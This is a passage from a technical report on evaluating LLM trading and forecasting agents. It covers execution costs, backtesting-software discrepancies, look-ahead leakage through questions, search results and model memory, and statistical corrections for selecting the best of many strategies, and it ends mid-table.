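Rankings also changed more when the top policies had similar Sharpe ratios. Whenever the first and fifth policies differed by less than 0.6, tau was 0.42 or lower. In calm markets they differed by 1.4 to 2.2, and tau stayed above 0.72.

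An evaluator has to rerun every policy under the new setting, because subtracting each policy's estimated costs did not correct the ranking here. A policy's own fill rate and slippage explained less than 2% of the variation in how far it moved in the ranking, because its new rank also depends on how the new setting affects the other policies.

The number of assets also mattered. With a fixed list of 11 policies in the volatile market, tau was 0.24 with two assets, 0.71 with three or five, and 0.85 with ten. The 0.21 came from a short test with few assets and closely matched policies, so it is close to a worst case. Test length had a less consistent effect. For a list of nine policies, tau was 0.44 after 12 decisions, 0.83 after 30, 0.39 after 60, and 0.89 after 120.

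Xue also separated re-pricing from re-running. For the same nine policies, replaying the near-ideal decisions under the default setting gave a tau of 0.56, so execution changed the ranking even with the decisions fixed. When the policies decided again, tau was 0.44. The further change could come from the agents' reactions to their new holdings or from random variation in the models' replies, and the experiment cannot separate these two causes.

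Positions were at most about 350 shares and each bar had a volume of about one million, so neither volume limit ever restricted an order. The default and low-limit settings were therefore effectively the same, but their taus in the volatile market were 0.21 and 0.27, which shows how much the results vary by chance.

### What a synthetic market leaves open

Because the prices are invented, the models cannot have seen them in training, and every policy can face identical conditions. However, the designer chose the trends, volatility and cost formula, so the experiment can show that a ranking is fragile but not how often real rankings are fragile. Orders still pending after the twelfth decision were cancelled, which penalises the settings with long delays. Unlike most trading agents, the LLMs also had no tools, news search or long-term memory.

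Results were milder when Xue ran the seven simple rules on real prices for eight exchange-traded funds and bitcoin, in one period from 2022 and one from 2025. Tau between the near-ideal ranking and the others ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, and the top three changed only under the wide-spread setting. Xue left out the LLM policies because the models might have memorized those periods.

The benchmark's starting position can also distort a comparison. Buy-and-hold began in cash, so it paid trading costs to build its portfolio. When it started with its target portfolio instead, it returned 2.5 percentage points more on average under the harsh setting. An agent can therefore look resilient to costs partly because its benchmark paid to buy positions that a long-term investor would already hold.

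### One strategy, five backtesting programs

Even fully stated assumptions can give different results in different software. Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, ran 15 strategies through their own backtesting program and four free packages (bt, vectorbt, Backtrader and cvxportfolio). They used data on 180 large US stocks from 2020 to 2024 and costs from 0 to 60 bp per trade.

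With no costs, all five programs gave the same result. With costs, their total returns differed by at most 0.5% for 12 of the strategies. The largest difference, 3.71%, came from a strategy that replaced its whole portfolio every month at 36 bp per trade. That difference is modest over five years, and each strategy's Sharpe ratio had the same sign in all five programs.

These figures describe the programs after repairs. Backtrader by default divides the commission rate by 100, so a user who enters 0.0018 to charge 18 bp pays 0.18 bp. It also rejected purchases that depended on cash from sales later in the same batch of orders. Yin and colleagues excluded another program, NautilusTrader, partly because it stopped after 62 of 1,258 trading days without an error message. Some of these problems came from settings or from how Yin and colleagues connected the software, so an experienced user might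 have avoided them. An inexperienced user would still have got a plausible-looking profit curve.

Two checks catch many of these errors. The first is to divide the total commission by the total value traded, which should give the intended rate. The second is to run the strategy in another program, first without costs and then with them. If the two programs' results differ without costs, the dates, prices or positions are probably wrong. If they differ only with costs, the problem is probably in the cost settings.

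### A minimum grid of settings

Anyone asked to rely on a simulated return can request the results below. These results use the cost and impact methods from the earlier sections, with values suited to the market the agent trades.

| Setting | What changes | Method |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | Nothing, but the authors state every assumption | Original run |
| Attainable | Fills at the first available price after the decision, with spread and fees | Re-price |
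| Double cost | As attainable, with spread and fees doubled | Re-price |
| Larger account | As attainable, with the capital the claim is meant to cover and the resulting impact | Re-price, then re-run if orders hit volume limits |
| Late | Orders arrive after the agent's slowest normal response time | Re-price for short delays, re-run for long ones |
| Missed fills | Limit orders fill only when the price trades through them, and the rest expire | Re-run |
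| Harsh | Double cost, late and missed fills together | Re-run |

Each row should show the return after costs, the lead over the benchmark, the Sharpe ratio, the largest fall from a peak, turnover and the share of orders filled. The benchmark should trade under the same setting and start from the same position as the agent. Each re-run row needs several runs, with the spread of results shown alongside the average. For a ranking, evaluators should put every agent through the grid and report how many places changed.

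The attainable row is the best single estimate, and the other rows show how much it depends on guesses. If the agent beats its benchmark in the attainable row but trails it at double cost, the claim depends on knowing the true cost to within a factor of two, and only quotes from the time of the trades can establish that cost. If the lead disappears in the attainable row, the rest of the grid is unnecessary. Authors who cannot share their trade list for commercial reasons can still fill in the re-priced rows and publish the totals.

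## Checking whether the model already knew the outcome

The grid above tests how a list of decisions would have traded, assuming the agent made them without knowing what happened next. In a test on past data, later information can reach the agent through the set of questions, the documents it retrieves, or the model's weights, which store what it learned in training.

| Route | How it happens | Check |
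|---|---|---|
| Question set | Someone writes or keeps a question because of what happened later | Could every possible answer have been confirmed by the day the researchers built the test? |
| Retrieved documents | A search limited to 2021 returns a page that its publisher updated in 2023 | What share of questions had at least one page with later information? |
| Weights | The training text reported the outcome | Does the forecast date fall after the training cutoff? If not, how does a clean model score on the same questions? |

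Blocking one way for a model to learn the outcome doesn't block the others. A model with no memory of the period can still find the result through a careless search, and cutting off web access doesn't stop it from recalling an election result it memorised.

### Questions that give away the answer

A model can sometimes infer the answer to a test question from the fact that the question has already been resolved. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher added the question to a test in 2025 because its answer was known by then. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a yes by 2025, and a model that knows the year of the test can infer that the answer is no. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which gives this example, also found real cases in published test sets.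 One set covers questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and includes "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could have resolved that early only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in this set and at least 10% in another had answers that could be inferred this way.

Questions written afterwards from news articles have a different problem, because news mostly covers things that happened. One such set asks whether someone will find a body inside a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the set's yes-or-no questions right. Other questions are missing from these sets. If a company shuts down early in 2025, its third-quarter revenue is zero, but a test set is unlikely to ask about it because few later articles mention the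 company. A stock backtest that uses today's list of large companies is distorted in the same way.

Keeping only questions whose deadlines have passed ensures that either answer could have been confirmed. An evaluator can also give questions written after the fact to a simple classifier that sees no news. If the classifier clearly beats the base rate, the wording contains information about the answer.

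The recorded resolution date also needs checking. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a test built from 300 resolved questions, let agents retrieve pages dated up to the day before resolution. For a question about a race in Monaco, those pages included a report of the race, dated on the last permitted day.

### Searches that return later pages

Most forecasting agents search the web. Researchers who test them on past questions usually tell the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues measured how well this works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026). They took resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, set the date limit to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then graded each page from 0 (no useful later information) to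 4 (reveals the answer).

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 393 | 389 |
| Pages with information from after the limit | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak (grade 3 or 4) | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

On 134 documents that people also graded, the model's grades matched theirs 76% of the time, and most disagreements were by one grade.

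The audit found four ways for later information to get through:

- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- **Related content.** A 2016 article had a sidebar about a December 2023 missile launch.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggests that there was none.

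Leaks are more common when the date limit is further in the past. About 46% of the pages Google returned contained information from after the limit when it was set in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it was set in 2025.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on scores using 93 questions from 2025, all after the tested model's cutoff. The model's Brier score was 0.244 with no documents and 0.242 with only clean documents. It improved to 0.108 with only the documents graded 3 or 4. They chose questions that each had a page revealing the answer, so the average effect over a whole test set would be smaller. In a real search, the agent would also have to pick the leaking pages out of a hundred.

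A search engine's ranking can also leak information about later events, because it reflects what later mattered even though each page may be old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only in the pandemic.

### Filtering the search results

A common remedy is to have a second model read each result and remove any that contain later information. Ma and colleagues compared four models on their 300 questions under three conditions. The score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

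| Model | No search | Date limit and content filter | Date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Removing the filter added 12.7 to 16.4 points. In the main benchmark, the best and worst of 27 model configurations were only 11 points apart, so the choice of filter could matter more than the choice of model. Not all of the gain is leakage, because the filter kept only 40% to 43% of the results and also removed legitimate material, such as schedules of future events.

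In an audit of 10,000 filtered results, 1.37% still contained later facts. Each question can draw on up to 20 results. If leaks were independent, a question that used all 20 would have about a 24% chance of including at least one. The true chance is probably lower, because leaks cluster on certain questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar rate for another filtered system, where 14 of the 76 questions that used web search (18%) had at least one flagged result.

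*AIA Forecaster* (2025) estimates that about 1.65% of its search results leaked and concludes that this did not materially affect its score. It tested this by assuming that the system had no skill on any question that seemed to have a leak. This rule is cautious but depends on finding the leaks, and in a validation sample the checking model caught 16 leaks and missed 9.

Paleka and colleagues point out that filtering can also bias a test. If an article suggested that an event would not happen and its publisher later added that it did, the filter removes the whole article, including the misleading evidence that a real forecaster would have seen. A safer test uses copies of web pages saved before the outcome, though someone has to collect them in time.

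### Returns before and after the cutoff

A model's memory is harder to inspect than its search results, so many researchers compare an agent's performance before and after the model's training cutoff. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, which has a cutoff of October 2023. It compared the second and third quarters of 2021 with the third and fourth quarters of 2024. The market rose by about the same amount in both periods (13.8% and 13.4%), but every agent's total return was 50% to 72% lower in the later period, and its Sharpe ratio was 51% to 62% lower.

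Two further experiments suggest that the agents relied partly on memory. GPT-4o and two other models correctly answered 85% to 93% of questions about past prices and market moves. When the researchers altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing news or replacing prices with random ones, 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. But knowing past prices does not prove that an agent uses them. In rta-bench-1, a model that remembered 2022 well did not forecast better when it saw the real company names. Unchanged predictions may also come from poor analysis rather than memory.

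The drop in returns has other possible explanations. The two periods had similar market returns but may have differed in volatility and in which stocks led. The five agents used the same model, stocks and dates, so they are not five independent tests. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio measured over half a year is about 1.4, and the standard error of the difference between two such periods is about 2.

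*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) ran a similar comparison on five large technology stocks and included simple rules, which have no memory. The table shows each strategy's return minus the return from buying and holding the five stocks, in percentage points.

| Strategy | April to September 2021 | July to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
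| Agent with Llama 3.1 70B | 19.3 | 4.0 | −15.3 |
| Agent with DeepSeek 3.2 | 20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Buy recent winners | 8.0 | 5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random weights | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
| Moving-average rule | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |

Random weights use no knowledge of the outcomes, yet they lost 10 points between the periods, so a drop of that size can occur without leakage. The language models fell further, which is consistent with leakage, but the evidence covers only five stocks and two half-years.

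The cutoff dates add more doubt. Benhenda puts DeepSeek 3.2's cutoff at July 2024, but *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists December 2024 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. If the later date is right, the model could have read about most of the second period, yet it had the largest fall.

### Why models that cannot have leaked fail the test

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) explains why the before-and-after comparison is unreliable even with plenty of data. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. They then split each model's questions at the middle date and compared its lead over the human crowd forecast in the two halves. Four of the five did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to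 0.061 Brier points, which an auditor would have read as leakage.

A model whose training data end in December knows the state of a war or an election campaign as of December, which helps a lot with a question about January and much less with one about September. This knowledge is legitimate, but its usefulness fades with distance from the cutoff, much as leakage disappears after it, so the comparison mixes the effects of recent knowledge and leakage.

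Zhang and Stadie prove that scores from a single backtest cannot separate forecasting skill from memory of the outcomes. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its training cutoff. Without memory, it could have scored anywhere from 0.15 to 1, the worst possible score, so leakage could have improved its score by anything from 0 to 0.85. More questions would not narrow that range. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff do not show that a backtest is free of leakage.

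### What a partial memory is worth

To estimate how leakage distorts a score, Zhang and Stadie assume that it pulls the forecast part of the way from the model's honest forecast to the true outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is the share of the distance covered, from 0 (no leakage) to 1 (the model knows the answer). The remaining gap is (1 − w) times the honest gap. The Brier score squares the gap, so the remaining error is (1 − w)² times the honest error, and the improvement is

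inflation = honest error × (1 − (1 − w)²) = honest error × w(2 − w)

Suppose a model with no knowledge of the outcome gives an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. Its squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the squared error falls to 0.3² = 0.09, a 75% reduction.

| Share of the leaked signal used (w) | Share of the honest error removed |
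|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% |

A vague memory that things turned out badly can therefore improve a score almost as much as knowing the answer. The formula also implies that leakage matters most for surprises. If a forecast made without leakage was 90% and the event happened, the error was only 0.01, so leakage could improve the score very little. This is a problem for trading backtests, because surprises move prices most.

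Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by planting leaks. They trained two copies of an open-weight Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's documents gave the outcomes. Questions without planted documents showed no effect. The Brier score improved by about 0.01 with one document per question, about 0.04 with 16, and 0.063 with 64. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted most of these results well but overstated the gain on the hardest questions. It also assumes that leaked information always favors the correct outcome, which this experiment could not test because every planted document was accurate.

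### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Measuring leakage requires a reference from outside the backtest, and a known cutoff date can serve as one. Recency fades gradually, but memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. If the model's error jumps at that date, the jump measures leakage. This method, called regression discontinuity, makes three assumptions:

- Honest forecasting ability changes smoothly across the cutoff.
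- Nothing after the cutoff can leak, which rules out models with web search or later training.
- The documented cutoff date is accurate.

The jump measures leakage only near the cutoff. It is often too small, because little had yet been written online about events from the last weeks before training ended. It can also be too large, as in the planted-leak experiment, where it was 0.052, about twice the true average inflation of 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to lean towards "no" and did worse on later questions.

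Zhang and Stadie looked for jumps in four leading models by comparing them with two models that had later cutoffs, and found no significant jump at any model's own cutoff. They also compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that two older models in its family had made before the outcomes were known. This second comparison showed a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because only 60 questions fell before the cutoff, the first comparison gave an insignificant jump of 0.034 for GPT-5.5, and dates with no cutoff produced jumps of up to 0.048.

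The method finds leakage where other evidence documents it. On dated programming problems, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 percentage points at its own cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its own. Neither model's success rate fell significantly at any other date tested.

### Comparing with a clean model

The other reference is a second model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. The Brier scores below are invented and cover the same questions, split at the tested model's cutoff.

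| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Clean model | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Estimated leakage | | | 0.05 |

The clean model also scored 0.03 better on the older questions, because they were easier or closer to what it knew. The remaining 0.05 of the tested model's gap counts as leakage. Adding it back to the tested model's 0.14 gives an adjusted score of 0.19.

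Without leakage, the clean model's performance has to change over time in the same way as the tested model's, though it can be worse overall. This is hard to guarantee because a weak model may gain little from recent knowledge, which makes the tested model's legitimate gain look like leakage. In Zhang and Stadie's main test, using the weak GPT-3.5 Turbo as the clean model gave an apparent leakage of 0.055. With GPT-5, which they had chosen beforehand because its profile was similar to the tested model's, the estimate was not significantly above zero.

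The same was true of all five models tested this way, although the simple before-and-after comparison had suggested leakage in each. The models could still have leakage, because the tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.10, and most of the planted leaks were smaller.

### Testing only on later events

The cleanest remedy is to test a model only on questions where both the forecast date and the outcome fall after its training cutoff. For example, if a question opens in March and resolves in December, a model trained on text up to June has three months of news that a March forecaster lacked.

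A published cutoff does not guarantee that a model knows nothing about later events. GPT-4o normally denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the official one, it gave the correct date of 15 November. They caution that it might have guessed, since the press had discussed a November visit in October. A company's instructions to its chatbot can also contain later news. Anthropic's reportedly mentioned the January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

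Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date as a safe limit on what it could know, as long as nobody updates the model or its instructions afterwards. Ma and colleagues appear to use dates close to release. Their date for GPT-5.4 is 5 March 2026, whereas Zhang and Stadie give its documented cutoff as August 2025.

Testing a model only on the period after its release leaves little data. A model released in August and tested until December has a four-month record, and the standard error of its annualized Sharpe ratio is about 1.7. Forecasting tournaments on unresolved questions avoid leakage by design but have the same shortage of data.

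### Hiding names and dates

Researchers mask names and dates to stop a model from using its memory, but models can often identify the company anyway, as the OLIVIA test showed. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) adds that masking can damage the meaning of a text. A model may therefore score lower after masking because the text has lost information, not because the model can no longer use its memory.

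Dates in a prompt matter as much as names when checking whether a model already knew the outcome. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models the economic statistics available in a given month and asked for predictions. Some prompts hid the date, some added only the date, and some gave a false one. It then measured how much more often a model predicted falling markets in crisis months, such as those of late 2008, than in calm years.

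Adding only the date widened this gap significantly in all six models from 2026 and in four of five from 2025. None of the three 2024 models with usable results showed the effect. When given a false date, the affected models tended to predict the crisis of that period, even though the statistics came from another time. This shows that the models use what they know about a period, but not necessarily that they recall exact outcomes. The test needs no backtest and costs about $19 to $30 for a mid-priced commercial model, so an evaluator can run a version of it on almost any agent.

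Masking can still be useful as one of several safeguards. In *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026), an investment writer describes a test by a Tsinghua University team that hid the identities of Chinese stocks and controlled for training dates. Five of ten models beat the index between January 2024 and April 2026, the best by 48 percentage points. But the best stock-picking alpha was only 0.2%, and the other nine were negative. These figures don't measure leakage because they don't include the same models' returns with the names visible.

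### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

Some researchers tell the model to use only information from before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this on nine models and about 470 questions, some of which had resolved before every model's cutoff and the rest after. The models' average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243, so the two sets of questions were about equally hard.

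Telling the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of their gap. It worked best for business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst for politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Knowledge of heavily reported events may be harder to suppress.

Reading the model's reasoning did not reveal the problem. Models trained for long reasoning mentioned no later events in 98.8% of their answers, but their remaining gap was larger than that of the other models (0.086 versus 0.064). An evaluator who searches the agent's reasoning for later events could therefore approve a badly contaminated backtest.

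The human baseline rules out difficulty as an explanation but not recency. Comparing two models on the same questions helps more. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1, which has an earlier cutoff, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions from after both cutoffs, they scored about the same (0.23 and 0.21). Some of the gap of about 0.07 may come from legitimate knowledge in DeepSeek's newer training data rather than from leakage.

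### Models trained only on earlier text

A model trained only on text from before the test period cannot remember the outcomes. But developers have to train a new model for each cutoff, and these models are small. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built a series with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. As a check, they asked each model to name US presidents, and none correctly named a president elected after its cutoff.

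A trading strategy that used this series of models to read company news had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.76 for a conventional model. He and colleagues conclude that at least 54% of the conventional model's result remains without leakage. The other 46% is partly due to their models being less capable. They were trained on about 70 billion tokens, while one of the conventional models in the comparison was trained on 2.2 trillion.

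A fairer comparison uses models that differ only in their training cutoff. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models of the same size, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024, and had them rate 61,290 headlines as good or bad for a stock. In the clean version, the previous year's model rated each year's headlines, while in the leaky version the 2024 model rated all of them.

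| Model family | Sharpe ratio, clean | Sharpe ratio, leaky |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT (4 billion parameters) | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT, fine-tuned | 0.86 | 1.46 |

Leakage raised the first two ratios by 14% and 4%, far less than the falls in *Profit Mirage*. But it added 70% for the fine-tuned PIT model, so the effect is not reliably small even in small models. An older study, *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), also found similar trading results for models with different cutoffs. Larger models memorize more, however, so these small models probably understate the problem for the large ones that most agents use.

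### Why leakage cannot be deducted like a fee

An evaluator can deduct fees from a backtest's profit because the fee schedule and the trade list determine their size. An evaluator can't do the same for leakage, because the backtest doesn't show whether none, some or all of the profit came from the model's memory of the outcomes.

Applying the same discount to every return from before the model's training cutoff would not correct for what it remembers. Halving those returns, in line with *Profit Mirage*, would understate the performance of an agent that makes no use of its memory and overstate that of one whose profit comes entirely from it. The effect also differs between trades. An agent might earn nothing from memory on most days but remember a crash, and that one trade could produce most of its profit.

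An evaluator can deduct the effect of a model's prior knowledge when a clean reference exists. With the DatedGPT models, the evaluator can replace 3.65 with 3.20. In a forecasting test, the evaluator can use Zhang and Stadie's adjusted score, provided they report its uncertainty and the assumptions behind it. Zhang and Stadie's two methods require a score with fixed limits, such as the Brier score or the share of correct forecasts, so they do not apply directly to trading returns. Large commercial models usually have no version that is identical except for an earlier cutoff.

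Results from before the model's training cutoff are not evidence of skill without a reference to compare them against, though they can still help developers find software errors and estimate trading costs. If an agent has a five-year backtest and four months of results since its model's release, only those four months count toward its track record.

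## Correcting for the number of strategies tried

A backtest can use attainable prices, account for every cost and contain no leakage, and still show a profit that came from luck. This happens when someone tests many strategies and reports the best one. That strategy's result combines any skill it has with the luck that helped it beat the others, and only the skill carries over to new data.

In *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, Sun and Lyuu (2022) simulated 800 days of a random walk, in which past prices contain no information about the next move. They then searched the settings of a simple calendar rule for the highest Sharpe ratio over the first 400 days. The best settings had a ratio of 1.62 in those 400 days and about −1.02 in the next 400.

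### What counts as a try

A try is any run whose result could have become the headline figure. AI agents have more settings to vary than most trading rules, and some agents run tries on their own.

| Choice | Example | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Rewording the instructions after a losing backtest | Every version tested |
| Model | Running the same agent on six LLMs | Six, if the report highlights the best |
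| Random seed | Repeating a run because the model's replies vary | Every seed if the report gives the best one, no extra tries if it gives the average |
| Stock list | Dropping two stocks that lost money | Every list tested |
| Test period | Starting the test a month later | Every period tested |
| The agent's own drafts | An agent backtests 40 rules and submits one | All 40 |

These choices multiply, so four models, five prompts and five seeds make 100 runs. Bailey and López de Prado (2021) point out in *Finance Is Not Excused* that even a rule that buys on one fixed day of the month and sells on another has 435 possible pairs of days.

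The strategies an agent drafts itself are the hardest to count from outside, and they are cheap to produce. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, reports that an LLM search through 100 candidate strategies cost about $1.80 with GPT-4.1 and $6.80 with Claude Sonnet 5, and took between 28 and 80 minutes. An evaluator therefore needs a log of every variant, like the one Dehkordi and colleagues kept for OLIVIA. Readers also select the best of many attempts when they pick the top model of a live contest.

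### The best of N unskilled tries

Suppose that N strategies have no skill, so each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Over y years of data, their measured ratios scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1 ÷ √y. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give the expected value of the highest one, assuming that the tries are independent:

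expected best Sharpe ratio = K(N) ÷ √y

K(N) = (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

K(N) is the number of standard deviations by which the luckiest of N tries beats the average. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577), and e is about 2.718. For 100 tries,

K(100) = 0.423 × 2.326 + 0.577 × 2.680 = 2.53

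Someone who backtests 100 worthless strategies on one year of daily data should expect the best one to show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5.

| Independent tries | Four months of data | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The length of the test matters more than the number of tries. Going from 100 tries to 1,000 raises the one-year figure by 0.7, while shortening the test from a year to four months raises it by 1.9. Short tests are a particular problem for LLM agents, because the clean period after a model's release is often only a few months.

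The formula assumes that unskilled strategies earn nothing on average, so for an agent that mostly buys stocks, the evaluator should calculate the ratio from its returns above the benchmark, after costs.

### Minimum backtest length

The same formula gives the shortest backtest for which the best of N unskilled tries has an expected Sharpe ratio no higher than some target:

minimum length in years = (K(N) ÷ target)²

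For a target of 1, the minimum is about 2 years of data for 7 tries, 5 years for 45, 6.4 years for 100 and 10.6 years for 1,000. With four months of data, the expected best of two tries is already about 1.

Bailey and colleagues write that anyone who tries more than 45 strategies on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to find a Sharpe ratio of 1 without skill. That is too strong, since 45 independent tries have about a 44% chance of producing one. But the minimum backtest length offers little protection, because a backtest of exactly that length has nearly even odds of producing a worthless strategy that looks good.

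### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The deflated Sharpe ratio compares a reported result with the expected best of N unskilled tries, and takes account of how uncertain the result is. Bailey and López de Prado (2014) introduced it in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²)]

SR₀ = √V × K(N)

- SR is the reported Sharpe ratio per day, which is the annual ratio divided by √252.
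- SR₀ is the daily ratio that luck alone would be expected to give the best of N tries.
- V is the variance of the daily Sharpe ratios across all the tries.
- T is the number of daily returns.
- g₃ is the skewness of the returns, which is negative for a strategy with occasional large losses.
- g₄ is their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme days are more common.
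- Φ turns the result into a probability.

Suppose an agent reports an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.0 over 252 days, its returns are normally distributed, and the Sharpe ratios of the strategies tried varied only as much as expected by chance.

| Tries | Expected best by luck (annual) | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 92% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 40% |

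The usual pass mark is 95%. After 100 tries, the agent would need an annual ratio of about 4.2 to reach it. Strategies with occasional crashes score slightly lower. For example, with a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 8, the 92% in the second row falls to 90%.

The result also depends on V, which authors report even less often than N. In *Finance Is Not Excused*, Bailey and López de Prado state that for a Sharpe ratio of 1 over ten years, three independent tries are enough to bring the deflated ratio below 95%. This holds only if the Sharpe ratios of the tries vary more than luck alone would explain. If luck is the only source of variation, the deflated ratio is still about 99% after three tries, and it takes nine to bring it below 95%.

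### Harvey and Liu's haircut

Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, express the correction as a lower Sharpe ratio instead of a probability. They convert the reported ratio into a p-value, the chance that an unskilled strategy would do at least this well in a single test. They then adjust it for the number of tries:

adjusted p = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Finally, they convert the adjusted p-value back into a Sharpe ratio. The haircut is the percentage by which this ratio is lower than the original. In their example, a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over twenty years has a p-value of 0.0008. Adjusting for 200 tries raises the p-value to 0.15, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.32, a haircut of nearly 60%.

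They applied the method to three well-known stock strategies.

| Strategy | Reported Sharpe ratio | Haircut, 10 tries | Haircut, 50 tries | Haircut, 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares that are cheap relative to earnings | 0.43 | 27% | 50% | 62% |
| Recent winners | 0.67 | 11% | 19% | 23% |
| Low-risk shares bought with borrowed money | 0.78 | 5% | 8% | 9% |

The haircut shrinks quickly as the evidence gets stronger. The last strategy has the smallest haircut partly because its record is the longest. With a record of only one year, the same method cuts a ratio of 2.5 to roughly 0.35 after 100 tries.

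This version treats the tries as independent and guards against even one false discovery. Harvey and Liu prefer a milder correction that limits the share of false discoveries among the strategies that pass, because an investor can tolerate a few strategies that don't work. Even with this correction, given 300 tries, twenty years of monthly data and 10% yearly volatility, a strategy has to earn 7.4% a year to pass, compared with 4.4% for a single try.

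### The probability of backtest overfitting

An evaluator who has the returns of every try, and not only the winner's, can test the selection directly. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, describe how:

1. Put the daily returns in a table with one column per try, and cut the dates into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
2. Choose half of the blocks and find the try that did best in them.
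3. Rank that try among all the others in the remaining blocks.
4. Repeat this for every way of choosing half of the blocks. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870 ways.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the winning strategy ranks below the median in the blocks not used to choose it. They suggest rejecting a strategy if this share is above 5%.

Here is an invented example with three tries and four blocks. The figures are returns in percent.

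| Try | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | −3 | 5 | −1 | 2 |

Four blocks give six splits.

| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Winner's return in the other blocks | Its rank there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 0 | Last |
| 1 and 3 | A | −3 | Last |
| 1 and 4 | A | −1 | Last |
| 2 and 3 | C | −1 | Last |
| 2 and 4 | C | −4 | Last |
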